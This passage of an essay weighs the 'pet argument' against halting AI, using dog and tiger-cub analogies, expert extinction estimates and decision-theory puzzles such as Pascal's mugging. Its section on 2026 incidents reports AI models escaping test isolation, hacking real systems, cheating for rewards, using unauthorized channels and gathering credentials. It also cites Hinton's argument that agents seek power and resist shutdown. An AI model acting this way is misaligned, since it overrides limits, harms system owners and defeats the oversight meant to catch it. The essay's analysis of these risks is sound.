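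The growth of AI makes "giving up the pet" a misleading description of many proposed halts. A ban on training more powerful models would leave people with the models they have, so it is closer to deciding not to get a bigger dog. Yudkowsky's proposal would take away more, because shutting down every large cluster would probably interrupt existing services. The benefits people would forgo still count against either proposal.

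AI most resembles a dog in that both are selected for tameness. For many generations, breeders have favoured friendly dogs over dangerous ones. Developers also select for the behaviour they want, by adjusting a model during training according to how well it does, and they can do this far faster than any breeder. But training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, which may not be what the developers intended. Similarly, a breeder who chose dogs only by how many rabbits they brought home would get good hunters, but they might not be gentle. Selection is a reason to expect AI to be tamer than a wild animal, so this part of the argument holds, but only to the extent that developers can reward the right behaviour.

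Finally, the owner chose the dog and bears much of the risk. A few companies are building advanced AI, but a catastrophe would kill people who have never used it and have no way to inspect it. This weakens the argument as a defence of a company's decision to proceed, because accepting a risk yourself doesn't entitle you to impose it on others. But a halt would also impose losses on people who had no say in it, including patients waiting for new medicines. Since either choice affects people who haven't consented to it, there is good reason to make the decision publicly.

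### Hinton's tiger cub

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, compares AI to a different pet, a tiger cub. He told CBS, as Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, that people were like the owner of a very cute cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". In July 2025 an interviewer asked whether there was a 20% chance of the tiger eating its owner within 20 years. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said this seemed a good bet, though he had just described all such numbers as gut feelings.

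The tiger cub is a better model than the dog in one respect, because it grows. Hinton also gives a reason to expect advanced AI to be dangerous. An AI agent has to set itself subgoals to get things done, and gaining power and staying switched on both help with almost any goal. An agent could therefore resist people without being hostile to them. This argument doesn't depend on the tiger comparison and should be judged separately.

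Comparing AI to a tiger cub assumes a conclusion about how the animal will turn out. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, used the same image in a World Economic Forum podcast. He said that someone with a cute baby tiger doesn't know whether it will become a dangerous adult or a friendly one. The interviewer, Robin Pomeroy, objected that you can be pretty sure it will be dangerous. Pomeroy was right about tigers, but people know what tiger cubs become because they have seen adult tigers, and nobody has seen the adult form of AI. Comparing AI to a dog has the same problem, except that it assumes the animal will turn out friendly.

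Hinton does not use the tiger to argue for a halt either. In Shanghai in July 2025, he said that keeping a tiger is generally a bad idea and that an owner must either train it not to attack or get rid of it. He added that "for AI, we have no way to eliminate it", as Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports. That leaves training, and he has suggested devoting at least a third of computing resources to keeping AI aligned with human intentions. Someone could accept everything he says about the tiger and still reject a drastic remedy as impossible.

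### What the 2026 incidents add

Evidence about how models behave is more useful than another animal comparison. It would help to know what models do when a task goes badly and nothing seems to stop them from breaking the rules, whether stronger models behave better or worse, and whether developers can detect bad behaviour before it does damage. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents that bear on all three questions.

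In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during tests of their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four contributing causes: the models cheated to earn rewards, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through unauthorized channels and adopted goals from one another. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems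 during testing.

Anthropic found four such incidents. Its models were supposed to be practising in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of their tasks. When investigators replayed parts of the case that worried Anthropic most, adding stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic judged the incidents serious but narrow, since it found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task.

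The models behaved more like a retriever that crashes through a neighbour's window to fetch a ball than like a tiger that turns on people out of its own appetite. OpenAI's case is closer to what Hinton fears, because some of its agents drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

It is uncertain whether training will fix the problem. When Anthropic recreated part of its worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world. Dog trainers don't have to consider whether a dog has recognized that it is being tested. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release gave no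 warning of misalignment this severe.

The companies wrote these accounts about their own products, and the tests involved hacking by design, with fewer safeguards than usual. Even so, the incidents are strong evidence against treating AI as if it were already as tame as a family dog, though much weaker evidence that a more powerful system would kill everyone. They also show that AI can fail in small ways first, which supports the pet argument if developers learn from the failures quickly enough.

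### Laws on dangerous pets

Lawmakers restrict some pets more than others. In the United States, the Big Cat Public Safety Act of December 2022 banned private ownership of lions, tigers, leopards, jaguars, cheetahs and cougars, and public contact with them, according to Harvest Public Media's *Who can own big cats in America?* Existing owners could keep their animals if they registered them within 180 days, but they could not acquire more, according to *Big Cat Coalition* by Big Cat Rescue, a campaign group. The law therefore worked mainly by preventing people from getting new big cats. A ban on training stronger AI models would similarly leave existing models in use.

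Big cats killed few people. *Big Cat Public Safety Act* (2022), a fact sheet that the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats issued before the vote, counts about 300 dangerous incidents since 1990, in which four children and 16 adults died, or about 0.6 deaths a year. PETA's *Big-Cat Incidents in the U.S.* (2021), a partial list that the animal-rights group later extended to August 2024, has 25 deaths and more than 290 injuries. Its latest entries are an escape by two tigers in 2023 and a zoo visitor who put her hand through a tiger's fence in 2024. A fatal tiger attack has since drawn attention to the federal rules again. At the earlier rate, two or three people would die in four years without the law, so it is too early to tell from these figures whether it has saved anyone.

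Campaigners greatly overestimated the number of privately owned big cats, which made the crisis look larger but understated the risk from each animal. The bill cited an estimate of 20,000. Undark's *Are 20,000 Big Cats Caged in the U.S.?* (2024) found that owners registered about 100 after the bill passed. Some owners probably failed to register, but a 2021 paper had counted only 4,103 big cats under federal regulation. If there were 20,000 cats, 0.6 deaths a year is about one for every 32,000 animals, but if there were 4,103, it is one for every 6,700.

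For the average dog owner, the break-even risk was about 1 in 10,000 a year. If a tiger is worth as much to its owner as a dog, the campaigners' estimate implies that the owner should keep it, while the lower count implies that the owner should give it up. The comparison is rough, because the number of cats changed over the years and the victims included people other than owners, but it suggests that big cats are close to the point where the pet argument stops working. *Big Cats Fact Sheet*, a 2016 advocacy document, claims that tigers are 360 to 720 times as likely as dogs to be involved in fatal attacks.

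Opponents of the law exaggerated too. Bill Nimmo of the group Tigers in America told Undark that businesses had put the cost to their industry at $4.2 billion, while his own organization estimated about $80 million. People who care for the animals raised other objections. Mindy Stinner, who heads the Feline Conservation Foundation, said facilities were unsure whether a dentist who normally treats humans could still legally work on a big cat. The researcher Rachel Garner feared that zoos would struggle to help one another after a hurricane, because someone with 20 years' experience of tigers might need paperwork before helping to load one into a crate. Michelle Sinnott, a lawyer at the PETA Foundation, replied that the law had achieved its purpose of stopping cub petting, breeding and future private ownership.

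Since February 2024, it has been an offence in England and Wales to own an XL Bully, a large and muscular type of dog, without a certificate of exemption. Owners of exempt dogs must have them neutered, insure them, and keep them muzzled and on a lead in public. Animal charities objected that a dog's type is a poor guide to whether it will bite, and that the law would punish the owners of gentle dogs. Like the American law, the ban applies to a whole kind of animal, including individuals that have never hurt anyone.

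These laws show that calling an animal a pet isn't enough to rule out restricting it. People accept "it's only a pet" for a spaniel but not for a tiger, largely because of what they know about the two animals and the danger to the neighbours. The laws don't prove that restricting AI would be right, since lawmakers can overreact to frightening animals as easily as to frightening machines.

### Barnett's case against AI analogies

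Matthew Barnett, who wrote the parody about destroying all technology, thinks people should mostly stop arguing about AI by analogy. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett 2024) lists ten analogies from well-known writers and researchers, including comparisons to alien species, octopuses, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. He accepts that analogies can explain an idea or convey how someone feels about a problem, but he objects that listeners take them for evidence and come away with a detailed picture of future AI that nobody has justified.

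One analogy Barnett criticizes is similar to Hinton's tiger. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but "could just tear off your face" as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that an AI which seems friendly could turn out to be dangerous, but he sees no reason to prefer it to the retriever if the aim is to show that this is likely.

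Several readers disagreed. Chris Leong answered that most people need something concrete, and that the chimpanzee analogy is a useful correction for those who assume AI will turn out well if we raise it like a child. He recommended presenting two rival analogies together and explaining which one fits better. David Manheim objected to Barnett's own picture of the future, in which AI systems fill roles in human society and gradually grow more capable. Barnett had called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but Manheim considered it an appeal to intuition with its reasoning hidden, and so worse than an explicit analogy.

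Manheim has a point, but Barnett's stated expectations can be checked, unlike the comparisons with a golden retriever or a chimpanzee. Barnett expected that the behaviour of AI systems would be "determined directly by our engineering". The incidents of 2026 fit this badly, since OpenAI's engineering had helped produce behaviour that its engineers did not want. His expectation that AI would become part of everyday life has held up much better.

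Barnett criticized analogies that make AI seem dangerous, but his criticism applies equally to those that make it seem safe. Choosing a dog for the pet argument is as selective as choosing a chimpanzee, and perhaps more so, because people have domesticated very few species and the dog is the most successful case. Barnett accepts examples as evidence only if someone collects every relevant case, including the inconvenient ones, and works out how often things went wrong. Doing this for dogs means counting the dogs and the deaths they cause. People would have to agree on which cases are relevant before they could do the same for advanced AI.

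## How low the probability is, and whether a low one may be ignored

Most estimates of the danger from advanced AI are people's opinions, because the danger can't be calculated from past disasters, as it can with dogs. People in the industry call such an estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's figures, which range from 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The highest figure is about ten thousand times the lowest, though part of the gap comes from people estimating different things.

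### What the estimates refer to

The research group AI Impacts has questioned more specialists than anyone else. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on methods. In 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the probability, with no time limit, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

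Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites the 2024 survey in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Over half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed, mostly academics with no company ties, put the chance of the same outcome at 10% or more. The rise since 2023 may be smaller than it looks, because the share giving that answer in 2023 varied between 38% and 51% depending on how the question was worded.

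The mean of 16.2% is well above the median of 5% because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Someone who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean in the calculation. If nine doctors put your chance of dying in an operation at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, you should estimate your risk as the average, 10.8%, unless you have a reason to distrust the tenth doctor.

The results also depend on who chooses to answer. When researchers put nearly the same question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who worry about a subject go to events about it, and they may also be more willing to answer surveys on it. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied.

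Individual estimates get more attention than surveys. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Tim Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). This is precise by the standards of the field, since it includes an event and a deadline. Even so, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes it correctly and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance by 2036 would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

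Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of AI leading to extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hinton recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, is on the list with 46%. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of most people dying in that time at 20%. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

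Alexander's p(doom) of 20% doesn't cover every existential catastrophe he considers. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he uses it for the chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values. The total chance of an existential catastrophe is then 44%.

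"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures are not necessarily more alarming than Hubinger's estimate.

### The low estimates

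Professional forecasters have given some of the lowest figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions about politics and economics, and had them debate for months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%, but AI reached it in July 2025. This doesn't prove that their extinction estimates are wrong, but estimates that assumed slow progress now deserve less weight.

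In a later project, the institute had sceptics and worried experts debate for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The groups were much closer on whether AI would lead to some very bad outcome within a thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Many of the sceptics evidently thought the danger was real but a long way off.

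The blogger Bentham's Bulldog arrived at 2.6% in a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, by multiplying five estimates:

- a 90% chance that people build superhuman AI agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves the agents dangerously misaligned
- a 30% chance that researchers then fail to fix this
- a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut the agents down
- an 80% chance that the agents are then able to kill or disempower everyone

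Readers can see exactly where they disagree, but modest changes to the figures have a large effect on the total. Raising the two 30% figures to 50% brings it to 7.2%. The later figures are also easy to set too low, because each applies only if everything before it has already gone badly. If ordinary training has failed, for example, the problem is probably hard, so researchers are more likely to fail too.

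| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% or more, according to over half |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Alexander | 2026 | The first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity | None | 20% |
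| Bentham's Bulldog | After the book appeared in 2025 | AI kills or disempowers everyone | None | 2.6% |
| AI specialists | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Median 0.38% |

On all these figures, AI will probably not wipe people out, but the pet argument still has to pass the break-even test. A year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.8 percentage points to break even. The superforecasters put the whole risk at only 0.38%, so a delay can't cut it by that much, and the argument succeeds. At 2.6%, the delay has to remove nearly a third of the risk, and at 5% about a sixth. At these and the higher figures, the argument succeeds only if there is also reason to think that a delay would achieve little.

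Many of the people closest to the technology are not persuaded by the argument. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways a forecaster could estimate the risk. The first is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a young driver's risk from other young drivers' accidents. Extinction by AI has no past cases, so a forecaster has to pick a substitute, and the estimate depends on which one. The second is to calculate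 the risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no way to tell whether anyone's judgement about this is good.

Forecasts of very rare events are especially hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Even if the first forecaster is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and then the second forecaster will look better.

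Listeners may not realize how weak the basis for these estimates is. Gold (2026) writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when an alignment science lead says 10%, most listeners take it for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Alexander is open about how loosely he holds his own number. He thinks there is a 40% chance of a well-designed international pause, and acknowledges that this might seem to lower his p(doom) from 20% to 12%. He keeps it at 20%, mainly because he expects a pause to postpone the danger more than remove it, but he concedes that he may also be attached to a number that doesn't sound too high or too low.

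Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to impress customers or win favourable regulation. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was already discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but Amodei and these researchers could be sincere and still be wrong about the probability.

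Forecasting smaller disasters too can make the estimates easier to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, is part of a project in which AI programs predict losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Harford points out that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. The programs estimate the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Their record on small accidents will be less useful if the greatest danger is an AI that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

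This also weakens the pet argument, because anyone who says that nobody can estimate the probability can't go on to say that it is small. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that AI would change the world too radically for anyone to predict the outcome, that existential risk was one distant possibility among many, and that people should go ahead with AI. Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He compared the situation to an alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could give a well-founded probability that the aliens are hostile, but that would not be a reason to relax.

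In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen gives another reason for doubt. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains there that people who fear AI throw in "one dubious assumption after another", and Cowen says his own view is not far from this. A story with many doubtful steps is less likely than one with few, so this is a proper argument for a low probability, but it works only if the same disaster couldn't come about in many other ways.

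Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy, because they never conclude that AI is safe. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and should choose policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low. Someone who accepts this can oppose a halt without claiming to know that the danger is small. Their principle is a more defensible reason to oppose a halt than the pet argument's first premise, but a government that waits for reasonable people to agree may act too late.

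Being unsure about a probability also tends to keep it from being very low. If you find extinction risks of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, your overall estimate is the average, just over 5%. To get well below 1%, you have to be at least 90% sure that the worried experts are wrong.

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker and Alexander argued at length about the same questions in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one where an AI uses our bodies as raw material for paperclips. But in the letter's subtitle he grants that the dangers of AI are real, while adding that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

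Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise to omniscience, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. He also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

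Pinker's record counts against one reason for a low estimate, the belief that AI will never be capable enough to be dangerous. But Alexander's 20% estimate also depends on whether a capable AI would want to kill anyone, and Pinker's record doesn't show that it would.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), Pinker gave Alexander's probability as between one in five and one in three, and observed that this made extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The one in three comes from a post Alexander wrote in March 2023, and the one in five is his figure for 2026. The comparison with Rubio is less telling than it sounds, because Pinker took Rubio's odds from a betting market, where people lose money if they are wrong, but nobody could collect their winnings on a bet that humanity will die out.

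*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, quotes Pinker as calling such odds "moods with decimal points". This is a fair criticism of their precision, and Alexander himself says he rounds to 20% because people get annoyed by a figure like 18%. But a mood can make an estimate too low as easily as too high. "Preposterous" is also an estimate of probability, and it is harder to hold anyone to it without a number.

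Pinker also complains that alarm does harm. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he warned that people who keep hearing that humanity is doomed may stop trying to solve its problems, and that false alarms can lead to disasters, such as the invasion of Iraq over weapons that did not exist. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks AI poses many real risks, agrees that a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. Harford worries that talk of extinction distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics.

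These harms are a reason to be careful about how one warns people. They are drawbacks of a remedy and don't affect how likely the catastrophe is. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a reply to Pinker's book, argued that earlier mistaken predictions can't justify ignoring every new one, and that even a small probability of disaster would warrant some modest spending on AI safety. Pinker could accept that and still oppose a halt. According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it, and would not ban it. The gap between their estimates makes little difference as long as only mild remedies are being considered.

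### Pascal's mugger

If the most confident sceptics are right, the probability is tiny. Ignoring it would be common sense but would conflict with expected-value reasoning, because any probability above zero gives a large expected loss if the disaster is large enough.

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows how awkward this is. Yudkowsky devised it in 2007, and Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009. In one form, you are about to give money to a hospital, where it is certain to save one life. A stranger asks for the money instead, promising to use magical powers to save ten quadrillion people in another universe. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth. Ten quadrillion lives times one in a quadrillion is ten lives, so by expected value you should give him the money and let the patient die. If you decide he is a thousand times less likely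 to be telling the truth, he can promise to save a thousand times as many people.

Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough outcome outweighs any modest outcome that is certain. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism unless there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

Critics sometimes accuse people who fear AI of falling for the mugger. The charge would be fair against someone who wanted to halt AI to cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, even though a million people would certainly die as a result. The halt would save eight lives on average if we count only the eight billion people now alive. If we also count future people, and there could be ten quadrillion of them, it would save ten million on average, so a fanatic would support it.

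One can refuse the mugger without giving up expected-value reasoning. Bigger promises may be less believable, so the probability falls as fast as the promise grows. Keeping the money may also be just as likely to save ten quadrillion people as handing it over. The same doubt applies to remedies for AI risk. A one-in-a-billion chance that a halt saves humanity is hard to tell apart from a one-in-a-billion chance that it dooms humanity, perhaps by leaving people without a medicine they turn out to need. If the risk is 10%, there is much more reason to expect a good remedy to help than to harm.

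### Rounding small chances down to zero

A simpler way to refuse is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in the eighteenth century, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. According to the mortality tables of his time, a 56-year-old man had roughly that chance of dying within 24 hours, and men of that age do not live in fear of dying that day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the same policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), with a threshold of about 1 in two quadrillion. He argues that someone who always maximizes expected value can end up poor and close to death for no good reason after paying for one long shot after another.

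This policy explains why sensible people walk away from the mugger. Its main difficulty is that the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A dog at the break-even point has about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing its owner. Over the dog's remaining eight and a half years, the probability is well above Buffon's threshold. On any single day it is about 1 in 3.65 million, so an owner who applied the rule every morning would always ignore the danger. Hubinger's estimate also falls below the threshold when divided into days, since a 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 36,500 a day.

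One can also divide an outcome into the different ways it could come about. Pinker opens his November essay with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In mid-2030, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. The chance of events unfolding in exactly this way is minute, but so is the chance of any other equally detailed story, including those in which everyone survives.

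Philosophers have partly solved this by ranking all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring those at one end only if their combined probability is below the threshold. Extinction on Monday and extinction on Tuesday then count together, as do extinction by virus and extinction by drone. But it is still hard to believe that a slight difference in probability could matter as much as the threshold implies. With Buffon's number, a disaster might justify an enormous sacrifice if its probability were 1.01 in 10,000, but none if it were 0.99 in 10,000.

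### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that there is a more basic problem than where to set the threshold. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, they imagine you on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 99.8%. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your chance of getting any extra years is less than one in a billion trillion, so you will almost certainly die today.

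You could insist that the last ticket is the best, which is fanaticism. You could refuse one of the trades, but then at some point you won't give up a thousandth of your chance of success even for a vastly longer life. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and rounding small chances down to zero is one form of it. Or you could say that every trade was an improvement and yet the last ticket is worse than the first. In that case "better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas argue that all three positions have consequences that are very hard to accept.

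Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, and argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that people who reject it either are inconsistent in how they judge gambles with the same structure or let tiny differences in probability change their verdicts. They will also sometimes prefer the safe option even though they know that learning more would make them switch to the long shot, whatever they learned. The missing information could be about how well people lived in some ancient civilization, which nobody's choice today can affect.

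Wilkinson makes a strong case that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks. Most people will still find those drawbacks easier to accept than paying the mugger, and nobody has found a rule that avoids both.

### When the puzzles matter

None of these puzzles arises when the probability is one in ten or one in a hundred. A remedy that lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% saves, on average, 80 million of the people alive now. Whether that is worth the cost is an ordinary cost-benefit question, and one can answer it without taking a view on the mugger or on quadrillions of future people. Every figure in the table of estimates is above even Buffon's threshold except LeCun's, which is less than 0.01% and falls just below it. LeCun's estimate would have to be about 200 billion times smaller to fall below Monton's threshold as well.

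If the risk from AI were one in a billion, even a perfect remedy would save, on average, only eight of the people now alive. The pet argument would then succeed against any drastic remedy unless fanaticism is true and future people count. But nobody in the dispute has given a good reason to put the risk that low.

A remedy may have only a tiny chance of making a difference even when the danger is large. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a small company considers closing down. If its rivals would build the same systems a week later, closing would lower the risk by almost nothing. The company needs to know how likely its decision is to change the outcome, which it can't work out from the 10% figure alone.

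Small contributions raise the same problem. Suppose a billion dollars of safety research would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A donation of $1,000 then lowers it by one in a billion on average. If every donor rounds this down to zero and keeps the money, the research never happens. It makes more sense to judge the whole research programme first and then ask whether to pay a share.

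A treaty is different again, because most of its drawbacks arise only if it comes into force. Alexander thinks that if the United States sought a pause today, talks with China would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed one. Those odds don't make the attempt a poor bet, because if the talks fail, the world misses the benefits of a pause but also avoids nearly all its drawbacks. A country that pauses on its own, by contrast, faces all the drawbacks whether or not anyone follows.

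A pause that takes effect lowers the risk only if people use the time well. Alexander thinks the chance of doom is 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre team in a hurry. He also estimates that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance each of destroying itself through biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline, or about 14% in all. If those dangers would be negligible without the pause, a pause that removed his entire 20% risk from AI would make humanity only about six points safer, and one that removed half of it would increase the total risk. He still thinks a 30-year pause would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might not last the full 30 years, and he considers a pause of about five years an easy choice.

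## Whether irreversible catastrophe calls for a stricter rule

Under the break-even rule, extinction counts as a very large but otherwise ordinary loss. Many opponents of the pet argument reject this. They think nobody should weigh an irreversible loss by its expected value, and that even a small chance of one can justify a drastic remedy whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. If they are right, a halt to AI development could fail the break-even test and still be the correct choice.

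### Small risks that add up

In gambling and insurance, ruin is a loss so large that recovery is impossible. A gambler who loses everything, for example, can't place another bet to win it back. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that cost-benefit analysis should not be used when humanity or life on Earth faces ruin.

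One of their reasons is repetition. If a disaster has probability p each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it happens at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 1% annual risk of extinction adds up to 63% over a century. At one in 10,000 a year, humanity would more likely than not be extinct within 7,000 years. Anyone who accepts the risk one year because it seems reasonable has the same reason to accept it the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

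*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on LessWrong, uses the same reasoning to argue for refusing the risk now. If people accept an extinction risk whenever the benefits seem good enough, someone will keep persuading them to accept one more. Promising to refuse later doesn't help, because they can put off refusing again. The post makes exceptions if AI would reduce other extinction risks by at least as much as it adds, or if the alternative to building it would be worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

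The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year after, the total never reaches 2%, however long humanity lasts. A commenter under the post explains that AI might follow this pattern because a lab's success is supposed to make humanity safe enough to stop taking such risks.

But AI companies release one model after another, and a risk limit that sounds strict for one model can be very loose for a series. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. If companies applied that limit to each release, and each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th.

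Limiting the total risk avoids this mistake. People willing to accept a 2% risk in total could allow 1% for the next release, then halve the allowance with each release after that. This is still expected-value reasoning, applied to the whole plan instead of one step. Anyone who uses the pet argument to defend a new model should therefore also count the risks of all the later models they would defend with it.

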